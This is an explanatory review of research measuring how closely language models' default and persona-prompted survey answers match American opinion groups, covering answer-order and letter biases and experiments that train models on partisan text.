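### Further from the public than any group of Americans

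All 60 human groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was, though the comparison favours the groups a little because each is part of that public. By Santurkar and colleagues' calculations, most of the models matched the public, over all the questions, about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change, or agnostics match Orthodox Christians on abortion. This is a large gap, since the parties agree much more on many other Pew questions.

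The post-trained models did worse than the base models. When the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, the four base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814 against the whole public. AI21's post-trained model scored 0.801, and OpenAI's four post-trained models scored between 0.656 and 0.710.

The smallest model, ada, had the highest score, with one five-hundredth as many parameters as davinci. This is probably because it spread its probability widely, which raised its score, and not because it reflected American opinion best. The refusal rates support this explanation. Pew's respondents declined to answer 1.5% of the time, whereas the base models gave the "refused" option between 13% and 21% of their probability. A model that divided its probability evenly among four answers and a refusal would give the refusal 20%. This error didn't lower the base models' alignment scores, because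 the score leaves refusals out.

At the other extreme, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans comes near. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the model's answers reflected the wrong opinions or only too little variety. They made a second version of each ideological group's answers in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the modified answers of liberals and moderates better than their real ones. The researchers concluded that training on human feedback had pushed the model towards both liberal opinions and a caricature of them.

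### Which groups the models matched best

The base models had similar profiles. They came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The researchers describe OpenAI's post-trained models as closer to people who are liberal, well educated and well off, and to those who are not religious. These are the scores for four of the models with the answers in Pew's order:

| Group | j1-jumbo (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
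|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.797 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.828 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.797 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.828 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.794 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
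| Protestant | 0.810 | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Atheist | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.713 |

A model can be closer to liberals than to any other group and still match them badly. The base model davinci matched liberals better than text-davinci-003 did (0.774 versus 0.721), and it also matched every other group better. text-davinci-003 stands out because its match with very conservative people was 0.11 worse than davinci's, about twice the difference for liberals.

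Most differences between groups are small. For davinci, the gap between the lowest and highest income groups is 0.024, equivalent to moving about 7% of the answers to a four-option question by one step. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. On a subset of 500 questions, starting each question with a general instruction to read carefully and choose one option raised davinci's score with every age group by 0.04 to 0.05. Still, the broad pattern of better and worse matches stayed the same when the prompt or the order of the answers changed.

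The base models' profile may not reflect who wrote their training text. A model that spreads its answers evenly will come closest to whichever groups have the most evenly spread opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found this pattern with a Census Bureau questionnaire. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues calculated how closely evenly spread answers would match each party's on 59 economic questions from one of the same 15 polls. Their figures convert to OpinionQA scores of 0.83 with Republicans and 0.76 with Democrats, so a model with no knowledge of politics that spread its answers evenly would look Republican on those questions.

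### Was it the web text or the people who rated the answers?

Santurkar and colleagues conjecture that the base models resemble one another because of shared internet text, and that the opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models may come partly from the workers who wrote and rated example responses. In its paper on InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, OpenAI reported that these workers were mostly young white and Southeast Asian people with college degrees, which fits the groups that the post-trained models matched best. But the workers and data behind the models that OpenAI sold are not public, and the researchers say they cannot conclude that their method recovers the workers' opinions.

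The group scores complicate this explanation. With the answers in Pew's order, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 clearly favoured educated and wealthy groups. The scores of text-davinci-001 hardly varied with education or income, and text-ada-001 scored much like a base model. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. Both therefore differ from davinci in starting point as well as post-training. The study did not test code-davinci-002, so some of the apparent shift towards educated liberals could have occurred before post-training.

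Other comparisons in the study do suggest that post-training contributed. AI21's post-trained version of j1-grande is the same size as the original, but it matched conservatives less well, scoring 0.780 compared with 0.800. The two matched liberals about equally well. With the answers shuffled, text-davinci-001 leaned the same way as its successors. It scored 0.678 with liberals and 0.634 with very conservative people, while davinci had scored slightly higher with the very conservative.

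The researchers found several groups whose opinions every model reflected poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. They note that almost none of the workers who helped train InstructGPT were over 65, and suspect that widowed and very religious people are also hard to recruit for such work.

This explanation doesn't fit older people, because the models matched them poorly before post-training. The four base models, which involved no such workers, already matched people over 65 less well than those under 30, by 0.024 to 0.028. In OpenAI's post-trained models the gap was between 0 and 0.012. Shuffling the answers widened it to around 0.02, still less than the 0.03 or so in the base models. The training text may contain little writing by older people, or their answers may be less evenly spread than those of the young.

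The evidence about religious attendance is weaker. All four base models matched people who attend more than once a week about as well as people who never attend, and if anything slightly better. Both groups scored below occasional attenders with these models. The most frequent attenders fell clearly behind only after OpenAI's post-training.

### Telling the model which group to imitate

A model's default opinion cannot match two groups that disagree, but a model that has learned what each group thinks should match either one when told to imitate it. Santurkar and colleagues tested this steerability with 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus, Republicans and college graduates, on 500 questions that often divide them. For each question, they tried three forms of persona prompt and kept the one that scored best.

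All the models except ada gave answers somewhat closer to those of the groups they were told to imitate. Part of the gain may have come from keeping the best of three attempts, since the default answers had only one. Scores generally rose by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. For example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 when told to answer as a conservative and 0.773 as a liberal. The base model j1-grande reached 0.866 as a Protestant but only 0.799 as an atheist. The model with the smallest gaps was text-davinci-002, which scored between 0.795 and 0.822 for five religious groups, including atheists.

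Silicon sampling cannot repair all of these errors, because weighting the personas does not improve the answers for groups that a model imitates badly. The results are compatible with GPT-3's success at predicting votes. Those predictions used up to ten traits, including party, whereas each prompt here supplied only one, and many of the questions had no answer obviously tied to a party.

### Different groups on different topics

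If one kind of writer dominated the training text, a model should resemble the same kind of person on every subject. Santurkar and colleagues divided the questions into 23 topics and found the group whose opinions the model matched best on each. Their consistency score is the share of topics on which that group was also the model's best match overall, averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology. Scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada, with text-davinci-003 at 0.58. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but came closest to conservatives on religion.

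This counts against the idea that a model has absorbed the outlook of one type of American, though different people may well have written the text on different subjects. The measure is also harsh, because a handful of questions can change which group comes first when the top two differ by a few thousandths. Some topics have few questions, such as religion, which has 12.

### What newer models change

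OpenAI's later models did not become more representative by default. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran GPT-4.1 on almost the same questions, again using the probabilities of the answer letters. It scored 0.688 with the whole public, 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives. Text-davinci-003 had scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, so GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, matched liberals no better and conservatives slightly worse.

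The original study lacked clean pairs of base and post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues used three: Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model. They avoided answer letters altogether. Each model replied in its own words as if it were a survey participant, 100 times per question, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories. In a separate test, they asked the same models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. They did this for the whole public and for six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Their average distances, converted to OpinionQA's scale, give these scores:

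| Model | Answering as a participant | Estimating the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.91 |
| Even spread over the answers | 0.81 | 0.81 |

When the models answered as participants, each base model predicted the opinions of the public and all six groups better than its post-trained version did. The base models also beat an even spread across the answer options in 20 of 21 comparisons, so they had learned something about public opinion. But the margin was narrow, and on a measure that gives no credit for being close to the right answer, they beat the even spread in only 11 of 21.

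The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. In these three pairs of models, the exaggeration appeared only after post-training. The prompts may account for part of this, because a base model read an interview in which the participant had already said "I am a Democrat", whereas a post-trained model was told to give the answer that a person with that attribute would give.

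Post-training also made the replies repetitive, even though the researchers used a high temperature to encourage variety. Two answers from the same post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs as two answers from its base version. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found a similar loss of variety across countries. General post-training removed half the spread of survey answers and barely improved accuracy.

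Post-trained models that answered badly as participants were often better than their base versions at estimating what the public thinks. So when a post-trained model's default opinions don't represent the public, its training text may still have contained the public's opinions. The model may have learned them and still give a narrow range of answers when asked the question directly.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, reached a similar result with a single model, GPT-4o-mini. They compared its predictions with answers to 84 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The model predicted how each of 20 groups, defined by ideology, gender and race, would answer each question, for a total of 1,680 distributions. In one method it answered 20 times as a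 member of the group, and in the other it gave the group's percentages directly.

Stating the percentages gave the closer match in 77% of cases. It also produced about the right amount of disagreement, overstating it slightly on average. Answering as a group member produced far too little disagreement, and often the same answer all 20 times. That method matched more closely mainly where the group really was almost unanimous.

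The direct estimates were less accurate for conservatives than for moderates. Their typical distance from the survey results was 0.09, and it was about 0.015 larger for both conservative groups. Liberals were about as easy to predict as moderates, and race and gender made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The study had no base version of GPT-4o-mini for comparison, so its results can't show which stage of training caused the larger error for conservatives. Some of the accuracy may also come from recall, since the survey's results appeared seven months before the model's training data ended.

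The poor match with older people has also become less common across models. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asked several models to state percentages for OpinionQA and scored their answers from 0 to 100. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 for people under 30 and 92.1 for those over 65, and Llama 3.2 was almost as even. Mistral's large model had a gap of 3 points between the two groups, and the small OLMo 2 had a gap of nearly 7. The results for Claude and Llama suggest that the kind of text developers collect contains enough information about older Americans' opinions, at least for a model that is asked for an estimate and is good enough to make one.

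## The Census Bureau questionnaire test: are the answers opinions or habits of answering?

The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested all gave answers closest to those of roughly the same groups of Americans. That pattern could reflect who wrote the training text, or it could be a by-product of how a model picks among lettered answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with a Census Bureau questionnaire that asks for facts about people, not opinions.

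The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey. The questions cover sex, schooling, health insurance, work and income, and the survey has answers from about 3.2 million people. The researchers put the questions to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in the same way as Santurkar and colleagues, without saying whom the questions were about. A model that reflected the American population by default would assign about half its probability to each sex and little to having given birth in the past year.

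The team used entropy to measure how evenly answers are spread, on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when every answer gets an equal share. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1, an 80/20 split 0.72 and a 95/5 split 0.29. In the census data, entropy varies widely between questions. For example, the sexes are almost evenly split, but most people have not given birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of the base models' answers hardly changed from one question to another. It depended mostly on the model and was higher for larger models, so the answers seemed to depend little on the content of the questions.

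### The pull of the letter A

The researchers then asked each question with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the meaning of the answers would choose each letter equally often, because each answer appears equally often beside each letter. All the models showed a substantial bias towards A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. With GPT-2, swapping the positions of "male" and "female" could change the resulting population from having too many men to having too many women.

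In that test, the letter A always came first, so a further experiment on five families of models shuffled the letters and positions separately. The letter influenced the models' answers more than the position did. The researchers suspected this was because "A" so often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common opening word, small models favoured "I" instead. Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S, N and L, weakened the letter effect somewhat, but the models then responded more strongly to position.

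If the researchers are right, the preference for A is a bias from pre-training, but it reflects how English sentences begin and doesn't show whose opinions the training text contains.

Averaging over all the orders of the answers removes the effect of this habit. Suppose a model gives A 70% and B 30% whatever the two answers are. It gives "yes" 70% when "yes" is A and 30% when "yes" is B, which averages to 50%. If a second model gives "yes" 80% in one order and 50% in the other, its average is 65%, so it still leans towards "yes" after the letter effect is removed.

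In the census test, the base models' averaged answers showed almost no lean. Their entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size or training data. A model that put 99% on A every time would also average out evenly, so this result doesn't show that each reply was undecided. Other prompts, including one that told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household, gave much the same results in the open models.

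Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but this did not reliably bring them closer to the census. Post-training clearly helped only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an even spread than to the census.

### How an even spread can look like representation

A model that answers evenly will seem to represent any group that happens to be evenly divided. On a yes-or-no question, the OpinionQA alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the model's share of "yes" answers and the group's. Two invented models score as follows against three groups:

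| Group's answers (yes/no) | Model answering 50/50 | Model answering 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 80/20 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20/80 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers 50/50 matches an evenly divided group perfectly, though it may have learned nothing about that group. Averaged over hundreds of questions, it would score better on groups that are more evenly divided.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Pew questions behind OpinionQA and in about 2,300 questions from international surveys covering 60 national populations. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models generally appeared to match it. Every model they tested on these surveys also matched an imaginary population with evenly spread answers better than it matched any real group. The link between evenness and alignment did not hold for three post-trained Llama models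 when the answer choices were in their original order.

The OpinionQA base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew data, these people have the most evenly spread answers of any income, ideological or religious group. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers of any age or marital group. This difference in spread could explain why base models matched older people less well, even without a shortage of older writers in the training text, although the result does not rule out such a shortage.

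Santurkar and colleagues' ranking of groups held up when they shuffled the answers, but for base models this doesn't resolve the objection. Shuffling stops a model's preference for the letter A from favouring one opinion, but a model with no preference among the opinions still matches evenly divided groups most closely.

The shuffled scores are more informative about OpenAI's post-trained models. If evenness determined every score, all models would rank the groups alike, and they do not:

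| Group (answers shuffled) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 0.787 | 0.645 | 0.682 | 0.656 |
| Democrat | 0.784 | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.703 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.664 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.784 | 0.674 | 0.723 | 0.703 |

The base model matched the least educated group better than the most educated, while the three post-trained models matched the most educated group better. Shuffling also widened text-davinci-002's gap in favour of Democrats, from 0.020 to 0.044. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated groups could come from answering habits, but they did not run OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost. These scores suggest most of the shift was real.

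GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later post-trained model from OpenAI, does not fit the even-spread explanation either. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that when the model was told which group to answer as, it most often failed to match people's answers on the questions that divided people most. A model that spread its answers evenly would match people's answers best on those questions.

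### Telling a model's questionnaires from real ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had the models fill in whole census questionnaires, with each prompt summarising the answers the model had already given. They generated 100,000 records per model, or 500 for GPT-4, mixed them with equal numbers of census records, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was right more than 90% of the time for every model, when guessing would give 50%. In a version with the 2016 ANES items that Argyle and colleagues had used for GPT-3, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time.

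This is a severe test because the classifier can exploit any difference between the real records and the model's. Suppose 5% of real records report a birth in the past year, and half of the model's do. A classifier that used only this question, attributing records with a birth to the model and the rest to the census, would be right 72.5% of the time. A few such errors would be enough for the classifier to reach high accuracy, even if the model got most questions about right.

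The 99% figure and GPT-3's success on the same ANES items come from different tasks. GPT-3 was given a real respondent's other answers, whereas the models in the 99% result had only their own. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat these as separate abilities, so a model may predict a real person's missing answer well and still be unable to invent a realistic set of respondents. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to default opinions and doesn't refute silicon sampling, where a human survey supplies most of the information.

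### Order effects in people and in models

People also tend to favour early options in a written list and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud. But the models in the census test favoured A even when it was not listed first, which people are not known to do. This makes it harder to treat the models' bias as a realistic habit learned from human writing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite concurrent work that also found models' response biases to be mostly unlike those of humans.

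Order effects also tend to be larger in models than in people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes these effects as generally modest in human surveys. In its tests on versions of the small model Phi-3-mini, reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers disagree about which options models favour. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine post-trained models, varying the wording or the answers in eleven ways. All nine models favoured the last option, as people do in spoken interviews. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes the size of option bias as well established and its direction as disputed. Answer labels may partly explain the disagreement. The example scales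 in Rupprecht and colleagues' paper have numbered answers, so models can't favour the letter A, and in the census study too, position had more influence once A was no longer a label.

### Are larger and newer models less affected?

Larger models were more consistent in the tests by Rupprecht and colleagues. The share of cases in which a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change was often more than half for the two largest, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and under 5% for the smallest. But all the models had difficulty when the scale was reversed.

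The effects can still be large enough to distort comparisons between populations. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models 180 questions from international surveys. They reversed the answer scale, and separately had the model reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, so reversing the answer scale could change which country a model appears to resemble.

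Much of the instability comes from reading letter probabilities, the method behind both OpinionQA and the census test. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open post-trained models given persona prompts. The study reversed the order of the options and switched between lettered and full-text answers, then checked whether a model still gave the same answer for the same person. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, while making the same models write out one of the permitted answers scored 0.74. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method scored above 0.34.

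Post-training seems to make answers more consistent as well. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 1,235 OpinionQA questions, varying the wording, order and labels of the answers. The base models' answers were so unstable that they sometimes switched to the opposite position on the same question. Post-training cut the variance by about half. In the census study, the A-bias was about equally strong before and after post-training, but many of the models were older.

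Moore, Deshpande and Yang reached a more favourable conclusion about large models in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They found the answers fairly consistent across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. None of these comparisons isolates the order of the options, so a model could do well on all of them and still favour an option because of its place in the list.

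The newest evidence comes from outside opinion polling, in a study of how readily models give way to users. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that listing an answer first raised its share of responses by only about 2 points on average. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which moved 23 points towards the last option in a yes-or-no format and 16 points towards the first when it restated its view freely.

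Shuffling may also miss some habits. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the question's direction, the printed order and the answer labels. Several of the newest models looked unbiased when Huang only flipped the question, but varying all three revealed a tendency towards one kind of verdict. Counterbalancing order and labels cannot detect this tendency.

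Later models also do better than an even spread when researchers ask them to predict a described population. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including OpinionQA. In its basic form, their score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human answers / even spread's distance from them)

so 0 is no better than an even spread and 100 is perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 41. On an 80/20 question, a score of 41 could mean predicting about 62/38. The best base model scored 16, and ten models scored below zero. The post-trained models stated percentages for a described group, so their scores reflect what they could estimate about people and say little about their default opinions.

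Base models did better than their post-trained versions on the questions that divided people most. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which concentrates probability on fewer answers. Their scoring may also contribute, because in practice they divide by the average distance between an even spread and people's answers over a whole dataset. A model that always spreads its probability evenly then scores above zero on divided questions and below zero on lopsided ones. Some of the base models' advantage could therefore come only from spreading probability more evenly.

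### What to rule out before blaming pre-training

A study that treats a model's default answers as evidence of pre-training bias must first average them over different orders and labels for the answer options, and report how much they vary. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) automates the reordering and accepts different sets of labels. The study should also report how closely an even spread across the options would match each group's answers, because a model can reach that score without any information about the group.

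A more direct test is to compare two groups that are equally lopsided in opposite directions. The invented 50/50 model scores 0.7 with both the 80/20 group and the 20/80 group, while the 70/30 model scores 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. A gap between the two scores therefore shows that the model leans toward one answer.

The lean should also appear when the model replies in its own words. Huang used separate models to sort free-text decisions into verdicts. Two families of these models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The results also broadly matched a graded measure without a yes-or-no format.

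Researchers comparing the base and post-trained versions of a model need to read both sets of answers in the same way. Even then, a lean that appears only after post-training may have been present before, hidden by the base model's erratic answers. A consistent lean in the base model comes from pre-training, but finding out which text produced it requires experiments that change the pre-training text.

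## Changing the training text and watching the predicted opinions move

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of their training text, because the models differ in too many other ways. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave a political quiz to 14 language models. BERT, an early model from Google, and its relatives gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models. The researchers suggested that this was because the older BERT models had learned largely from books and the newer GPT models from the web, where writing tends to be more liberal. But BERT and GPT also work differently, and some of the GPT models had learned from human ratings, which the researchers mention as another possible cause.

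An experiment can avoid this problem by giving different text to copies of the same model. The method that needs the least computing is further training, in which a base model keeps predicting words as it did in pre-training, but on a smaller collection of text chosen by the researchers. Unlike post-training, this uses no instructions or ratings. If the copies' answers then differ by more than chance variation, the text caused the difference.

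### One GPT-2 for each party

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats. GPT-2 is a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. To find committed partisans among about a million active American users, the team looked at which politicians each user followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democrats. They trained each copy on 4.76 million tweets, all written before an ANES test survey of 3,080 adults in April 2020.

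That survey asked people to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each one, the models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A separate program scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers used the average as the measure of the party's attitude. They then checked whether the party whose model had the higher average also gave the higher rating in the survey.

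The two copies clearly differed. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's most probable next word was "liar", at 3.0%, and its probability for "hero" was 2.1%.

Jiang and colleagues tried four phrasings, from the bare name to "X is the". They compared the results with those of unaltered models that read "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think" before the phrase. They also tried a method with no language model, which found the tweets that mentioned a name and averaged their tone. Converted to the number of correct items out of 30, the results were:

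| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 21 | 21 |
| Unaltered GPT-2 with a party prompt | 21.6 | 23.2 |
| Unaltered GPT-3 Curie with a party prompt | 25 | 28 |
| Average tone of tweets (full names, surnames) | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-2 trained only on the tweets | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the tweets | 25.4 | 29.2 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over five runs. The best result, 97.3%, came from GPT-2 after further training on the tweets, using the prompt "X is the". Unaltered GPT-2 reached 77.3% at best, not far above the 70% that always answering "Democrats" would score. Training on the tweets therefore gave the model information about partisan feelings that it could not produce from a party label alone.

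Much of what the Republican and Democratic models learned was the text of the tweets. Each model went through its tweets ten times, and 65% of the Republican model's "X is the" completions and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in the training data. Simply averaging the tone of tweets by surname got 28 items right, about one fewer than the language model.

The scoring is also lenient. If Democrats rated a politician at 60 and Republicans at 20, a model would be right whether it predicted a large gap in that direction or a tiny one. Accuracy on this test therefore does not show that a model can predict how much the parties disagree or what share of either party holds an opinion.

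The models trained only on the tweets are more informative about pre-training because they started with random weights, so the partisan tweets were their entire pre-training text. They still got up to 27 items right. This is direct evidence that pre-training text can determine which opinions a model produces, at least when all of it comes from one side.

GPT-3 Curie, a larger base model, did nearly as well as the best GPT-2 even though it had no extra training on tweets. With its best prompt, it was wrong only about Anthony Fauci and Asian people. Its training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic made Fauci a partisan figure, so the Fauci error probably reflects the date of the text rather than its writers' politics. The two parties rated Asian people more similarly than any other item.

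Both partisan GPT-2 models gave the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang high ratings, and the tweets used to train them were also favorable to him. Jiang and colleagues think this is probably because Twitter users are not typical of their parties. If so, the further training passed on a bias in who writes tweets, and a skewed pre-training set should produce the same kind of error.

### A week of news from one outlet

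People also form opinions by reading what others write. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) trained copies of BERT, each on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. The sets averaged only about 380 articles. The study compared each copy's answers with those of people who named that outlet as their main news source in Pew surveys from March to June 2020.

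BERT fills in missing words, so the researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as "Requiring most businesses … to close is [BLANK]". They added up the probabilities of words meaning "necessary", did the same for "unnecessary", and divided each total by the unaltered model's figure to measure what the week of news had changed. The resulting scores correlated at 0.46 with the shares of people who chose each answer, compared with 0.27 for the unaltered model. When the researchers counted only the exact answer words, the correlation for the news-trained models fell to 0.19, so including synonyms mattered as much as training on the news.

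BERT's original training text predates the pandemic, so some of the improvement may come from learning about it at all. But the researchers could also find training sentences similar to a particular prediction. The Fox model gave more weight than the CNN model to the view that the virus was a minor threat to Americans' health. Among the ten sentences most similar to that view in each training set, more of the Fox sentences played down the danger. This matching connects a predicted opinion to identifiable text, though Chu and colleagues regard it as only a coarse guide to what influenced the model.

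The method worked poorly on a survey of consumer confidence, where the correlation was 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 on questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but negative on questions about how people's own finances had changed. A newspaper can influence readers' views of the national economy, but it contains little about whether a particular reader got a raise. Errors on personal questions may therefore occur because the training text lacks the answers, rather than because the people who wrote it were unrepresentative.

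### Left and right text, measured with a quiz

Feng and colleagues varied the political slant of the text more systematically. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six collections of similar size: left, centre and right news, and left, centre and right posts from the discussion site Reddit. The centre Reddit collection came from non-political forums. The researchers removed text that a classifier labelled as hate speech, to avoid creating hateful models.

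Feng and colleagues measured the effect with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements. It gives each person a social score and an economic score between −10 and 10, with negative scores for liberal or left-wing answers. Unlike an opinion survey, the quiz has no sample of the public to compare with. Its centre, zero, may not be the centre of American opinion, so a move towards zero does not mean that a model has become more representative. They note that critics also object to the quiz's vague statements, unclear scoring and libertarian bias.

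The models generally moved in the direction of their new text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller:

| Average change in RoBERTa's score | Social | Economic |
|---|---|---|
| After training on Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| After training on news | 0.64 | 0.61 |

A shift of 0.6 on a 20-point scale is hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording the questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a later test in which base models' answers varied too much with the wording for surveys to be a usable measure of their bias.

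Two other results make it more likely that the training text had a real effect. When Feng and colleagues split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. They also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, all on the same labelled examples. The versions first trained on left-wing text were one or two percentage points better at recognizing hate speech against Black people than those first trained on right-wing text.

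Training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text, or for more passes through it, did not push the model towards the extremes of the quiz. Feng and colleagues suspect that further training does not easily override what a model learned from its much larger original training set. If they are right, the original text may strongly influence a model's answers even when further training shifts them only slightly.

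*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a related experiment with survey questions. The base model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of 374 political questions. The researchers then trained models on one side's answers to 345 other political questions, which changed the models' default answers and made them worse at answering as a stated group. Training them again, this time to recognize which answer belongs to which group, restored that ability. The models then answered as the stated group 66% of the time, compared with 46% for the base model. Their default answers stayed where the one-sided training had put them. Strongly one-sided default opinions are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing about the other side.

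### What real training sets contain

These experiments used text that researchers had chosen for its slant. Real training sets are mixtures, and only a few developers publish theirs. Ceron and colleagues found that the pre-training sets of three open models contained about two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and that the models' policy positions closely matched those in the documents.

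The ratio depends on how well language models sort documents. In a test on news articles labelled by people, the system that Ceron and colleagues used found 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so it may have underestimated the imbalance. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles as political. Most neutral documents in a training set have nothing to do with politics and should be easier to sort. But about 94% of the documents are neutral, so if the system mislabelled just 2% of them, they would make up nearly a third of everything it called political.

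In a simpler check that didn't require a model to read the articles, Ceron and colleagues counted news articles by the known political leaning of the outlet. They again found more from left-leaning outlets in the three pre-training sets where they could do this. The topics also partly differed, with renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights prominent in left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws prominent in right-leaning ones. A training set can therefore have a different slant on each subject, so its overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is a poor guide to the error on any one survey question.

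The strength of the slant also varied by issue. Documents about law and order were fairly evenly divided in most of the training sets, and most of the models showed only a weak slant on that issue. We would expect this if the text shaped the answers, though the comparison covers only eight issues.

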